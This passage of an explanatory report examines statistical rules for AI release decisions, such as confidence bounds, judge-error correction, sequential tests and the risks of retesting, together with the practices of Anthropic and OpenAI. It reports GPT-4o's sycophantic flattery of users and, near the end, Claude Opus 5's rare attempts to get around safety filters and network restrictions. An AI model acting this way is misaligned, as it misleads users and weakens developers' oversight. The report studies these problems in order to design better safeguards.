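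Short tests are much less suitable for a release decision. A 25-item test estimated the full TruthfulQA score with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, which is good enough for a rough ranking but far too large to check a limit of 1.5 percent. The method also favors items that separate models. An item that every model passes contains no information about their differences, so the researchers dropped such items before fitting their statistical models. But a developer would want to know if its next model was the first to fail one of them.

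The researchers add that reproducing a benchmark score with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use. They also aren't certain whether there are two factors or three.

### Ranking models without an average

Earlier work compares whole distributions of results instead of averages. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) does this using stochastic dominance, an idea from finance.

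Model A dominates model B at first order if, for every level of severity, A is no more likely than B to give a response at least that severe. This condition is hard to meet, and second-order dominance only requires A to do at least as well as B on conditional value at risk (CVaR), whatever share of responses the tester counts as the worst.

The two hypothetical models from the comparison of tail measures show the difference. Out of 1,000 responses, model A gave 100 with a severity of 10, and model B gave ten with a severity of 100. Neither dominates at first order, because A is more likely to do some harm and B is more likely to do severe harm. But A dominates at second order, because the average severity of its worst responses is lower than B's for every share below 10 percent and equal from there on. People who dislike harm and prefer to avoid extreme outcomes should therefore choose A,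 even if they disagree about how much worse a severe response is. If neither model dominated at second order, they would have to settle that disagreement first.

Nitsure and colleagues compared their dominance method with the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others. Stanford's HELM leaderboards have used this measure. A model can have a high mean win rate by winning most comparisons narrowly, even if it loses the rest disastrously. Among 12 instruction-following models, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last by dominance.

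When there are several tests, the method first merges the results for each response. It converts every score into a percentile among all the models' results, then takes a weighted geometric mean. A single very bad result lowers this more than it lowers an ordinary average. With equal weights, a response at the 90th, 90th and 1st percentiles has an ordinary average of 60 but a geometric mean of 20. The developer must still judge which harm matters more when choosing the weights.

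Real data rarely satisfy dominance exactly, so the researchers measure how far each pair of models departs from it and use those measurements to rank the models. Rankings can also depend on which text the tester scores. In a toxicity test of five open models, Falcon 40B came fourth when testers scored only its output and second when they included the prompt.

Merging the tests before comparing models loses information about which failures occur together. Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers get past a safety filter and 2 percent contain working weapon instructions. The danger depends on whether these are the same answers. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to compare all the measures jointly. On the same instruction data, its ranking agreed with ChatGPT's grades more closely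 than the rankings from two methods that merge the measures first. Those grades measure answer quality, so this is only indirect evidence about safety tests. Comparing every pair of 12 models in both directions takes 132 statistical tests, and Rioux and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction to limit false findings.

The main drawback of these methods for a release decision is that they only compare models with each other. If every model became ten times as harmful, the percentiles and the ranking would stay the same. Dominance can show that a new model is no worse than the old one, but a developer needs a fixed limit to decide whether either is safe enough.

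### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these rules combine only the results a developer chooses to count. OpenAI made a serious mistake by leaving some results out when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release it.

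OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including those of behavior, gave generally favorable results. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some said its behavior felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their task, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

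OpenAI completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

No choice of weights for the tests would have prevented this, and neither would requiring a pass on every test, because none of the tests that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI mainly used its tests for problems such as deception to track progress.

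The user test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test measured the same kind of ratings, so one would expect the model to do well, as it did, whether or not it had become sycophantic. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

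OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem together.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its testers. OpenAI largely agreed. Problems with behavior, such as deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is indirect or consists of testers' impressions. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

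It did not say how strong a tester's objection must be, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If any objection could stop a launch, a large group of testers would cause false alarms, just as a long list of tests does. OpenAI could have investigated the objection without cancelling the update, by asking the testers what felt off, writing prompts in which users describe bad plans or false beliefs, and comparing the old and new versions' answers before launching.

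## How should a release rule allow for uncertainty?

A typical run in the example, leaving out the unexplained tenth, finds about 11 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, a rate of 1.1 percent. That is below the limit of 1.5 percent, but the true rate may be above it. A release rule has to state what the developer does when the evidence is unclear.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A developer can release a model unless the test shows that it is beyond the limit (the proof-of-danger rule), or release it only if the test shows that it is within the limit (the proof-of-safety rule). With 11 harmful responses in 1,000, the 95 percent lower bound on the true rate is about 0.6 percent and the upper bound is about 1.8 percent. A limit of 1.5 percent lies between these bounds, so the test proves neither danger nor safety. The developer would release the model under the proof-of-danger rule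 but wait under the proof-of-safety rule.

The table shows how often each rule makes its typical mistake. The dangerous model's true rate is 3 percent, and the safe model's is 0.75 percent.

| Distinct prompts | Proof of danger: dangerous model released | Proof of safety: safe model not released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 34% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Small, noisy tests favor release under the proof-of-danger rule and delay under the proof-of-safety rule, so developers have a reason to test less under the first and more under the second. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact lower bound on the rate of harmful responses is zero when a test finds none. In that case, the proof-of-danger rule would allow release after a single prompt.

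Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules for a developer replacing an old model with a new one. The new model was allowed to be slightly worse than the old one on each of 32 kinds of task, but on one of them its actual drop was just over the limit. The proof-of-danger rule released it in 99.7 percent of trials and the proof-of-safety rule in 2.6 percent. A rule that only compared the measured scores with the limit released it in 41 percent.

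Such a tiny violation is hard to detect, but the proof-of-danger rule can miss larger ones too. In another of their calculations, the new model is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The proof-of-danger rule releases the model 56 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for the proof-of-safety rule.

Correcting for the number of tasks made the proof-of-danger rule worse, because the correction requires stronger evidence of harm on each task. With one task instead of 32, the rule released the harmful model in 92.7 percent of trials. The proof-of-safety rule needs no correction if the model must pass on every task.

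However, proof of safety can be out of reach. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tried to certify updated versions with about 36 test images per digit. Every update failed, including some that were more accurate on average. The tolerance was 3 percentage points, but with 36 images their method has a margin of error of about 41 points. By the same formula, an update that scored exactly as well as the old network would have needed about 6,700 images per digit. (Their method makes few assumptions about the scores, and a more specialized one would need fewer.)

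When an update failed, Zhang and colleagues kept the old network. That is a sensible fallback if the old model is known to be safe. But small losses can add up. A developer that allows each update to be 0.2 points worse than the last could lose 2 points over ten updates. Comparing every update with a fixed reference model avoids this.

The 95 percent level is a convention. It means that a model exactly at the limit would pass at most one test in 20, not that 95 percent of released models are safe. A developer can instead choose the level by weighing how bad each mistake would be. If it considers clearing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it needs evidence that lowers those odds 100-fold. Kaur calculates that 458 prompts without a harmful response lower the odds that the harm rate is 1 percent rather than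 0.5 percent by a factor of ten. By the same formula, lowering them by a factor of 100 takes about 915 prompts.

### Calculating the upper bound

The 3/n rule covers only tests without a failure. If k of n responses were harmful, the upper bound is the rate p that satisfies:

probability of k or fewer harmful responses out of n, at rate p = 0.05

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is exact for any sample size, unlike ranges based on the standard error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to bound the share of attacks that a safety filter misses, and gives it in a form most spreadsheets can calculate: BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k).

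| Harmful responses | Measured rate | Upper bound | Within the limit of 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% | Yes |
| 11 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% | Not shown |
| 110 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.3% | Yes |

The last two rows have the same measured rate, but only the larger test supports release. A developer that has to prove safety therefore needs either a larger test or a model whose rate is well below the limit. With 1,000 prompts, it can accept at most eight harmful responses.

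The 10,000 prompts must be distinct, because counting ten runs of the same 1,000 as 10,000 would make the bound too low. The calculation also assumes the judge is always right.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

People make better judges than AI models for many kinds of response, but labeling 10,000 responses by hand is expensive. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set of AI verdicts. Their procedure is a proof-of-safety test that corrects for the judge's mistakes:

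1. People label a small random sample of responses, and the judge labels the same ones. This gives the judge's catch rate (the share of harmful responses that it flags) and its false-flag rate (the share of safe responses that it flags).
2. The developer converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag responses from a model exactly at the limit. This is: false-flag rate + (catch rate − false-flag rate) × limit.
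3. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
4. The developer lowers the converted limit by a safety margin to get the critical value.
5. The model passes only if the judge flags a smaller share of the large sample than the critical value.

For 95 percent confidence, the safety margin in step 4 is 1.645 standard errors. With C for the converted limit, L for the original limit, T for the catch rate and F for the false-flag rate:

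standard error = √( C(1 − C) ÷ N + L² × T(1 − T) ÷ h + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F) ÷ s )

N is the number of responses in the large sample, and h and s are the numbers of harmful and safe responses that people labeled. The three terms account for chance variation in the large sample, uncertainty about the catch rate and uncertainty about the false-flag rate. Having fewer human labels makes the last two terms larger and the test harder to pass.

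Suppose people label 2,000 responses and find 22 harmful. The judge flags 20 of those 22 and wrongly flags 4 of the 1,978 safe ones, so its catch rate is 91 percent and its false-flag rate is 0.2 percent. The converted limit is 1.56 percent. With 20,000 further responses, the margin is 0.27 points and the critical value is 1.30 percent. If the judge flags 240 of them, or 1.20 percent, the model passes. The human labels alone would not have been enough to pass it, because 22 harmful responses in 2,000 give an upper bound of about 1.6 percent on the harmful rate.

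More AI verdicts would help only a little. Even an unlimited number would raise the critical value only to 1.34 percent, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap".

Using the judge can be worse than relying on the human labels alone, and Feng and colleagues derive when this happens. If the limit on harmful responses is 1.5 percent, the true rate is 1.1 percent and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses, the judge helps only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 7 in 1,000 safe responses. The judges in the earlier voting example wrongly flagged 100 in 1,000. With such a judge and the same sample sizes, a model that never gave a harmful response would have about an even chance of passing. Direct human labeling is better in that case, though the developer would need more than 2,000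 labels.

The guarantee is also weaker than the abstract's claim to control false clearances in finite samples, because the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. With only 22 harmful responses labeled by people, that term could be larger than the 5 percent it is added to. The formula can also understate uncertainty when the judge's mistakes are rare. If the judge had wrongly flagged none of the 1,978 safe responses, the formula would treat the judge's false-flag rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail for rare events and suggest using exact bounds instead.

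*Noisy but Valid* tests its method on toxic comments, hate speech and a set of chatbot answers, and in a simulation with a limit of 25 percent. In those tests, an existing method called prediction-powered inference usually cleared more of the safe models than the paper's method. Prediction-powered inference estimates the failure rate from the judge's verdicts, then corrects that estimate by the average difference between the verdicts and the human labels. The paper's method has the advantage of showing which of the judge's errors is causing the problem.

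Both samples must come from the same kind of response. A judge calibrated on plain questions may have very different error rates on jailbroken ones, and the procedure can't detect the difference. Developers should also choose their judge using separate data, because the judge that scores best on the labeled sample probably does so partly by luck.

### Release, hold or test further

With 11 harmful responses in 1,000, the test has proved neither safety nor danger, so a sensible rule allows a third outcome. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, uses both bounds to define it. Applied to a limit on harmful responses, the rule is:

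- release if the upper bound is at or below the limit;
- hold if the lower bound is above the limit;
- test further in all other cases.

With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 1.5 percent, the developer would release the model if it gave 8 or fewer harmful responses, hold it if it gave 23 or more, and test further if it gave 9 to 22. The middle range is wide because 1,000 prompts is a small sample for such a low limit.

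A release rule can have three outcomes and still ignore uncertainty. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one used in 38 test runs of a marketing chatbot. A new version goes ahead if it reaches fixed targets on five measures, including a safety pass rate of at least 95 percent. Engineers investigate a version that narrowly misses a target and reject one that scores below 70 percent of any target. The outcome depends on how far each score is from its target, but not on how many test cases the score is based on. The smallest test set had 59 scenarios. Even if all of them had tested safety, a version with two failures would have met the safety target, although its true failure rate could have been as high as 10 percent.

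*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes the AGO gate, which an Italian IT company uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate accounts for uncertainty by estimating the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 points lower than the old version's. In its stricter setting, the gate blocks the release if that probability is at least 80 percent, sends the case to a person if it is at least 40 but below 80 percent, and otherwise approves the release.

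The simulation ran 1,000 comparisons for each of five test sizes. A naive rule approved the new version if its measured pass rate was no more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. In the table, false clearance means approving a version that was really 5 points worse, and false alarm means not approving one that was equally good.

| Test cases | False clearance, naive | False clearance, AGO | False alarm, naive | False alarm, AGO |
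|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

Across all five sizes, AGO's false-clearance rate was 22.2 to 35.1 percent, compared with 29.3 to 41.8 percent for the naive rule. Its false-alarm rate was 23.8 to 48.6 percent, but most false alarms led to human review and only a few to a block. In a more lenient setting, with the review threshold at 50 percent instead of 40, AGO cleared 29.8 to 43.9 percent of the worse versions, so it could do worse than the naive rule.

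These false-clearance rates are high because AGO is still close to a proof-of-danger rule. It approves a version that has a 39 percent chance of being too much worse. A proof-of-safety version would approve only if that chance were below about 5 percent, but it would often delay equally good versions, for which the estimated chance averaged 25 percent even with 200 test cases. Changing the thresholds to reduce false clearances therefore increases these delays, and vice versa.

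AGO's treatment of missing results is a good idea whatever thresholds a release rule uses. If the judge returns an unreadable score, AGO sends the case to a person and never counts it as a pass, so a judge's refusals can't make the model look safer.

### Testing until the model passes

Rules of this kind control the chance of a mistake in one test, and repeated testing defeats them. Suppose a developer releases a model whenever its measured rate on 1,000 prompts is no more than 1.5 percent. A model with a true rate of 1.9 percent passes about 20 percent of the time. If the developer keeps trying with new prompts, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is:

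1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

After ten attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 89 percent. A team may retest this often without being dishonest, if after each failure it fixes a small bug or finds a plausible fault in the test equipment.

The proof-of-safety rule has the same weakness. If a model at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, it has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts and a roughly even chance in 14. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a more general result for AI systems that generate answers, check them and revise them until one looks good enough. If every check has at least some fixed chance of wrongly approving an answer, the system will eventually release a bad one.

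Each attempt needs fresh prompts, because otherwise the team can tune the model to the old ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, a 2026 paper on safety filters, uses separate data for developing a filter, certifying it and reporting its final performance. But fresh prompts alone don't solve the problem, because the 67 percent figure already assumes them.

The developer also has to limit the total chance of a false clearance. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing that chance among the attempts in advance. A developer could allow 2.5 percent for the first attempt, 1.25 percent for the second, 0.625 percent for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. With 1,000 fresh prompts each time, the model could then be cleared with at most seven harmful responses on the first attempt, six on the second and five on the third. Drug makers likewise have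 to fix the maximum number of retests before they start.

The same precaution applies when a rule can require further testing. Suppose the developer plans from the start to check the results after 1,000 prompts and, if they are unclear, again after 10,000, allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error at each check. The upper bound for 110 harmful responses in 10,000 then rises only from 1.29 to about 1.33 percent, and the model still passes.

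### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

A developer can also get many attempts at once by testing many checkpoints. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true rate of 1.6 percent, just beyond the limit, and each is tested on 1,000 prompts. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 1.1 percent, the same as an ordinary run in the example. The chance that at least one passes the proof-of-safety rule is about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single checkpoint.

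With enough candidates, a false clearance becomes almost certain. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 new models that were all slightly beyond the tolerated drop. When the developer could release any model that passed a test at the 5 percent level, it released a harmful one in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 100 reduced this to 3.0 percent. This is the Bonferroni correction again, but here it limits false clearances, so it makes each model harder to clear. The simulated models were independent, but neighboring checkpoints tend to succeed and fail together, so the problem would be smaller for them.

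A less demanding remedy is to pick the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test only that one on a fresh set. The developer can search as much as it likes beforehand, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Another is to test the checkpoints in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first failure. Only the checkpoints that passed are eligible.

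The winner's score needs a fresh measurement too. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes an automated search for a better harness, in which each round produced two candidates and a higher score was better. Three of the winners scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search selected them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when the researchers measured them again. In a safety test, the same selection effect would make the chosen checkpoint's harmful-response rate look too low.

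To correct for this, outsiders need to know how many versions were tested and how similar they were, and they usually know neither. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a site where people vote for the better answer, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). Ordinary error bars are too short for a model picked this way. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 versions and publishing only the best added about 50 points to its rating, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one. A developer that publishes a safety score should therefore also say how many checkpoints it tested and how it chose among them.

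### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

The ten runs had a mean of 1.6 percent and a median of 1.1 percent, so a developer that picks between them after seeing the results can decide whether the model passes. Suppose each run has a one-in-ten chance of using the bad serving configuration. A developer committed to the mean would hold the model back in about 65 percent of ten-run tests, because one bad run is enough to push the mean over the limit. A developer that uses the lower of the mean and the median would release it in more than 99 percent of tests. Choosing the judge, the excluded prompts or the stopping point after seeing the results has a similar effect.

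Writing the rule down in advance prevents this, and the developer would have to defend the median before knowing which decision it favored. Committing to the median early doesn't make it a good choice, though, since the developer would release the model just as often.

A good written rule also states what a result would not show. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* set out in advance how to decide whether a model had new types of bad behavior. If reviewers found fewer than ten cases of each new type in about 700,000 samples, the researchers could conclude that no new type occurred more often than about once in 35,000 samples. If reviewers found ten or more cases of any new type, the researchers would not draw that conclusion. The rule assumes that there are at most ten new types and that reviewers miss none that reach ten cases.

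In İşcan's study, a small language model read technical requirements and proposed how to connect sensors in a machine, and a separate program decided which proposals to release. Before anyone had written the test tasks, İşcan set a rule that the upper bound on the share of released proposals that were wrong could be no more than 5 percent. Meeting that rule takes at least 59 releases, even if none is wrong. The program released 83 proposals, all correct, which gave an upper bound of 3.54 percent.

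To avoid counting similar cases as independent evidence, the rule also required the releases to come from at least two-thirds of the 24 machines, with no machine accounting for more than a fifth of them. Even so, later tests outside the benchmark produced one wrong release among 146. For one in 146, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 3.2 percent, so the later result is compatible with the earlier bound.

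### Looking at the results as they come in

A test with a fixed number of prompts can waste money. If a model gives harmful responses to 30 of the first 200 prompts, there is little point in sending the other 800. But stopping whenever the results look good is another form of testing until the model passes. Sequential tests let the developer check the results after every response without raising the total chance of a false clearance.

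One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1. The developer chooses in advance a rate comfortably within the limit of 1.5 percent, such as 0.75 percent. After each response, the developer multiplies the score by the probability of that response at 0.75 percent divided by its probability at 1.5 percent. A harmful response halves the score, and a safe one raises it by about 0.8 percent. If the model's true rate is at or above the limit, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The developer can therefore release the model as soon as the score reaches 20. If the score falls to 1/20 first, the developer holds the model, and a model with a true rate of 0.75 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of being held.

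A model that gives no harmful responses passes after 395 prompts, and each harmful response adds about 91 to the number needed. After 1,000 prompts, the developer can release with up to six harmful responses. The limit is lower than the eight allowed by a test planned for exactly 1,000 prompts because the developer can stop at any time.

Statisticians call a score like this an e-process. Cho and Sun use one to decide when a coding system should release its answer, and in their case study it released fewer wrong programs than rules based on confidence or stable scores. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is closely related. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to check whether a change has made an AI agent worse, with "inconclusive" as a third verdict. A test with a fixed number of attempts needs about 100 per task to detect a 10-point drop, so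 checking 50 tasks at $5 to $15 per attempt would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test cut the number of attempts by 78 percent in experiments with three kinds of task.

Savings of that size are unlikely for a model close to the limit. If the true rate is 1.1 percent, the score in the example doesn't rise on average, because the developer's comparison rate of 0.75 percent was too optimistic. If the developer had chosen 1.1 percent instead, the score would take about 5,000 responses on average to reach 20.

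The choice of method matters even more when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequential bound that works for any failure rate and also allows release, rejection or further sampling. The bound's margin of error depends on the number of responses but not on the failure rate. For a limit of 1.5 percent, the bound would require about 14,000 responses without a failure, compared with 395 for the running score.

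## How do AI developers combine results in practice?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish long accounts of their safety tests. They usually explain how they summarized each test, but say much less about how they used those summaries to reach a decision. Senior staff make that decision by weighing the evidence, and none of the documents discussed here contains a formula for it.

### Maximum or average

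In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic chose different summaries for different tests:

| Test | Summary | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | Best of 30 trials, in most tests | Above most thresholds | Varies by task |
| Two long virology tasks | Best of five attempts | 0.79 and 0.90 | Below 0.5 rules the ability out, above 0.8 points to it |
| Virology questions with images | Mean | 48% | 22%, the experts' average |
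| Hard software problems | Mean of ten trials | 21.24 of 45 | 22.5 |
| Virology protocol trial | Mean over participants | 6.6 critical failures | 1.8 |

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities are rule-out tests. If the model scores below a threshold, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the capability. If it scores above the threshold, the test can't rule the capability out, and Anthropic has to look for other evidence. Taking the maximum score suits such a test because an overestimate can only lead to more caution.

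If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, its average looks harmless, but there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of 30 attempts will succeed. With five attempts the chance is only 23 percent, so scoring a model on its best of five attempts is a much weaker precaution than scoring it on its best of 30.

The same arithmetic magnifies a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes 2 percent of failed attempts, a model that can't do the task at all has a 45 percent chance of at least one recorded success in 30 attempts. Checking for this error takes little work, because a person only has to read the highest-scoring transcript. If that success turns out to be spurious, the next-highest score replaces it.

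Anthropic also has rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has a capability. For these it generally wants consistent, reliable performance, which one success in many attempts can't demonstrate. But on the virology tasks, it compared the best of five attempts with the rule-in threshold of 0.8. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on the influenza task, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, so a difference of 0.1 between two best-of-five scores may well be noise.

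For its automated biology tests, Anthropic also reports the highest score from any checkpoint, including versions without safety training. Some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so taking the best score in each field can produce a set of results that no single checkpoint achieved. Using the highest score is reasonable for capabilities, since a skilled user might bring out an ability that the final version seems to have lost. It would make no sense for a harmful-response rate, because a version trained without safeguards is expected to comply with harmful requests.

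Taking the highest score can also mislead when a danger requires a model to succeed at two things at once. One test asked models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every model could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. Combining the best assembly score with the best evasion score would have overstated the danger, because no single design achieved both scores.

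### Just under the threshold

On the software test in the table, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems over ten trials, just short of the threshold of half (22.5). Whether that counts as a pass depends on how the trials are summarized. The last two rows below are rough estimates that assume the model's chance of solving a problem ranges evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the 45.

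| Summary of the ten trials | Problems solved | Against 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average trial | 21.24 | Below |
| Best trial | About 25 | Above |
| Problems solved at least once | About 40 | Far above |

Under the same assumption, the average has a standard error of about 0.9 problems if the question concerns only these 45 problems, which puts the result about 1.5 standard errors below the threshold. If the 45 represent a wider set of similar problems, the standard error is about 2.1 problems, and chance could easily explain the gap.

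An average is a fair choice for measuring how reliably the model does a few hours of programming. The choice mattered little here, because Anthropic used the test for an early checkpoint in its policy and had already taken the precautions that checkpoint requires.

### The virology trial

In the protocol trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without the model's help. Graders counted critical failures, up to 18 per protocol. Many failures mean the model isn't much of a danger.

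In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures in the model-assisted group as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 after doing further analysis and consulting experts, saying that 1.8 better reflects the obstacles people meet when they take a complicated protocol into a laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model passed under either threshold.

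The change still matters for later models, because a group averaging three failures would have set off the old warning but not the new one. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the trial whether it moved the threshold before or after seeing the results. The new threshold may be better, but a developer that relaxes a threshold should give the date of the change and report the result under both thresholds.

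Comparing models is harder, because the participants had different amounts of time:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Failures fall as participants get more time, so these figures can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that trial conditions may explain some of the differences. Comparing each group with a control group that had the same number of days avoids much of this problem, and in that comparison the assisted participants made significantly fewer critical failures. But the threshold applies to the assisted group's average, which also depends on the participants' skill and how long they worked.

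An average over participants can also hide the participant who matters most. Ten people with six or seven failures each could average 6.6, but so could a group in which eight people had eight failures each, one had two and one had none. The trial was meant to detect people like the last one, who produced a protocol free of critical failures. A developer should therefore report the best protocol and the number of participants below the threshold along with the mean.

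Anthropic's other biology trial came closer to this. Twenty molecular biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to devise new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would treat the result as a warning only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

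That rule does take individuals into account, but the model counts as dangerous only if both conditions hold. It is a proof-of-danger rule, and with only 20 people it favors clearing the model.

### Anthropic's move toward overall judgments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally relied on thresholds that triggered specified protections. By early 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that a new model was below some of these thresholds, and the company relied heavily on a staff survey to assess Opus 4.6. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

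Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess all its deployed models together and take account of the protections around them. Each new model's system card explains how that model changes the overall assessment. Anthropic still uses thresholds, but they are part of a wider judgment.

Written thresholds also require judgment. Anthropic's new policy described AI that would compress two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A test score could have stayed the same while what it was supposed to be evidence for changed.

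The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is an example of the new approach. For weapons of known types, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it did and applied the matching protections. It argued that the exact answer matters less when the protections are already in place. This reasoning is sound for the release decision, since both answers lead to the same action. However, outsiders learn less about how close a model is to the threshold, which they would need to know if the protections failed.

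For new types of weapons, Anthropic's judgment went against the automated scores. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the biology tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field and that Opus 5 was below the threshold. That evidence may have been better than the scores, but an outsider cannot reproduce this kind of judgment from a table of results.

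Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the danger from the model's own unwanted behavior, as very low. It reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and showed no new alarming tendencies. Comparing a new model with one already rated saves work, but small increases in risk can add up over a chain of such comparisons, just as they can over a series of slightly worse updates.

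The evidence also included monitoring of real use inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found that these attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. The rate is low, but ten million completions could still include up to 1,000 such attempts. Whether that is compatible with "very low" depends on what the attempts could reach, which the rate doesn't measure.

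In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called one result inconclusive and raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents. Developers making an overall judgment can consider such evidence immediately, whereas a formula would have needed a term for incidents in advance. But outsiders can't tell from the new rating how much the estimated probability rose, or how much of the rise came from the incidents.

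### OpenAI and the burden of proof

OpenAI also leaves the decision to people. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends protections, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, in-depth reviews supplement the automated tests, and written reports on capabilities and protections inform the decision.

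The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. The standard for a release can therefore depend on what competitors do, which tests of the model don't measure.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the EU's Code of Practice and California law. The evidence it lists for risk assessments includes model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, experience with other models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. The framework doesn't specify how to weight these kinds of evidence or explain what happens when two of them conflict.

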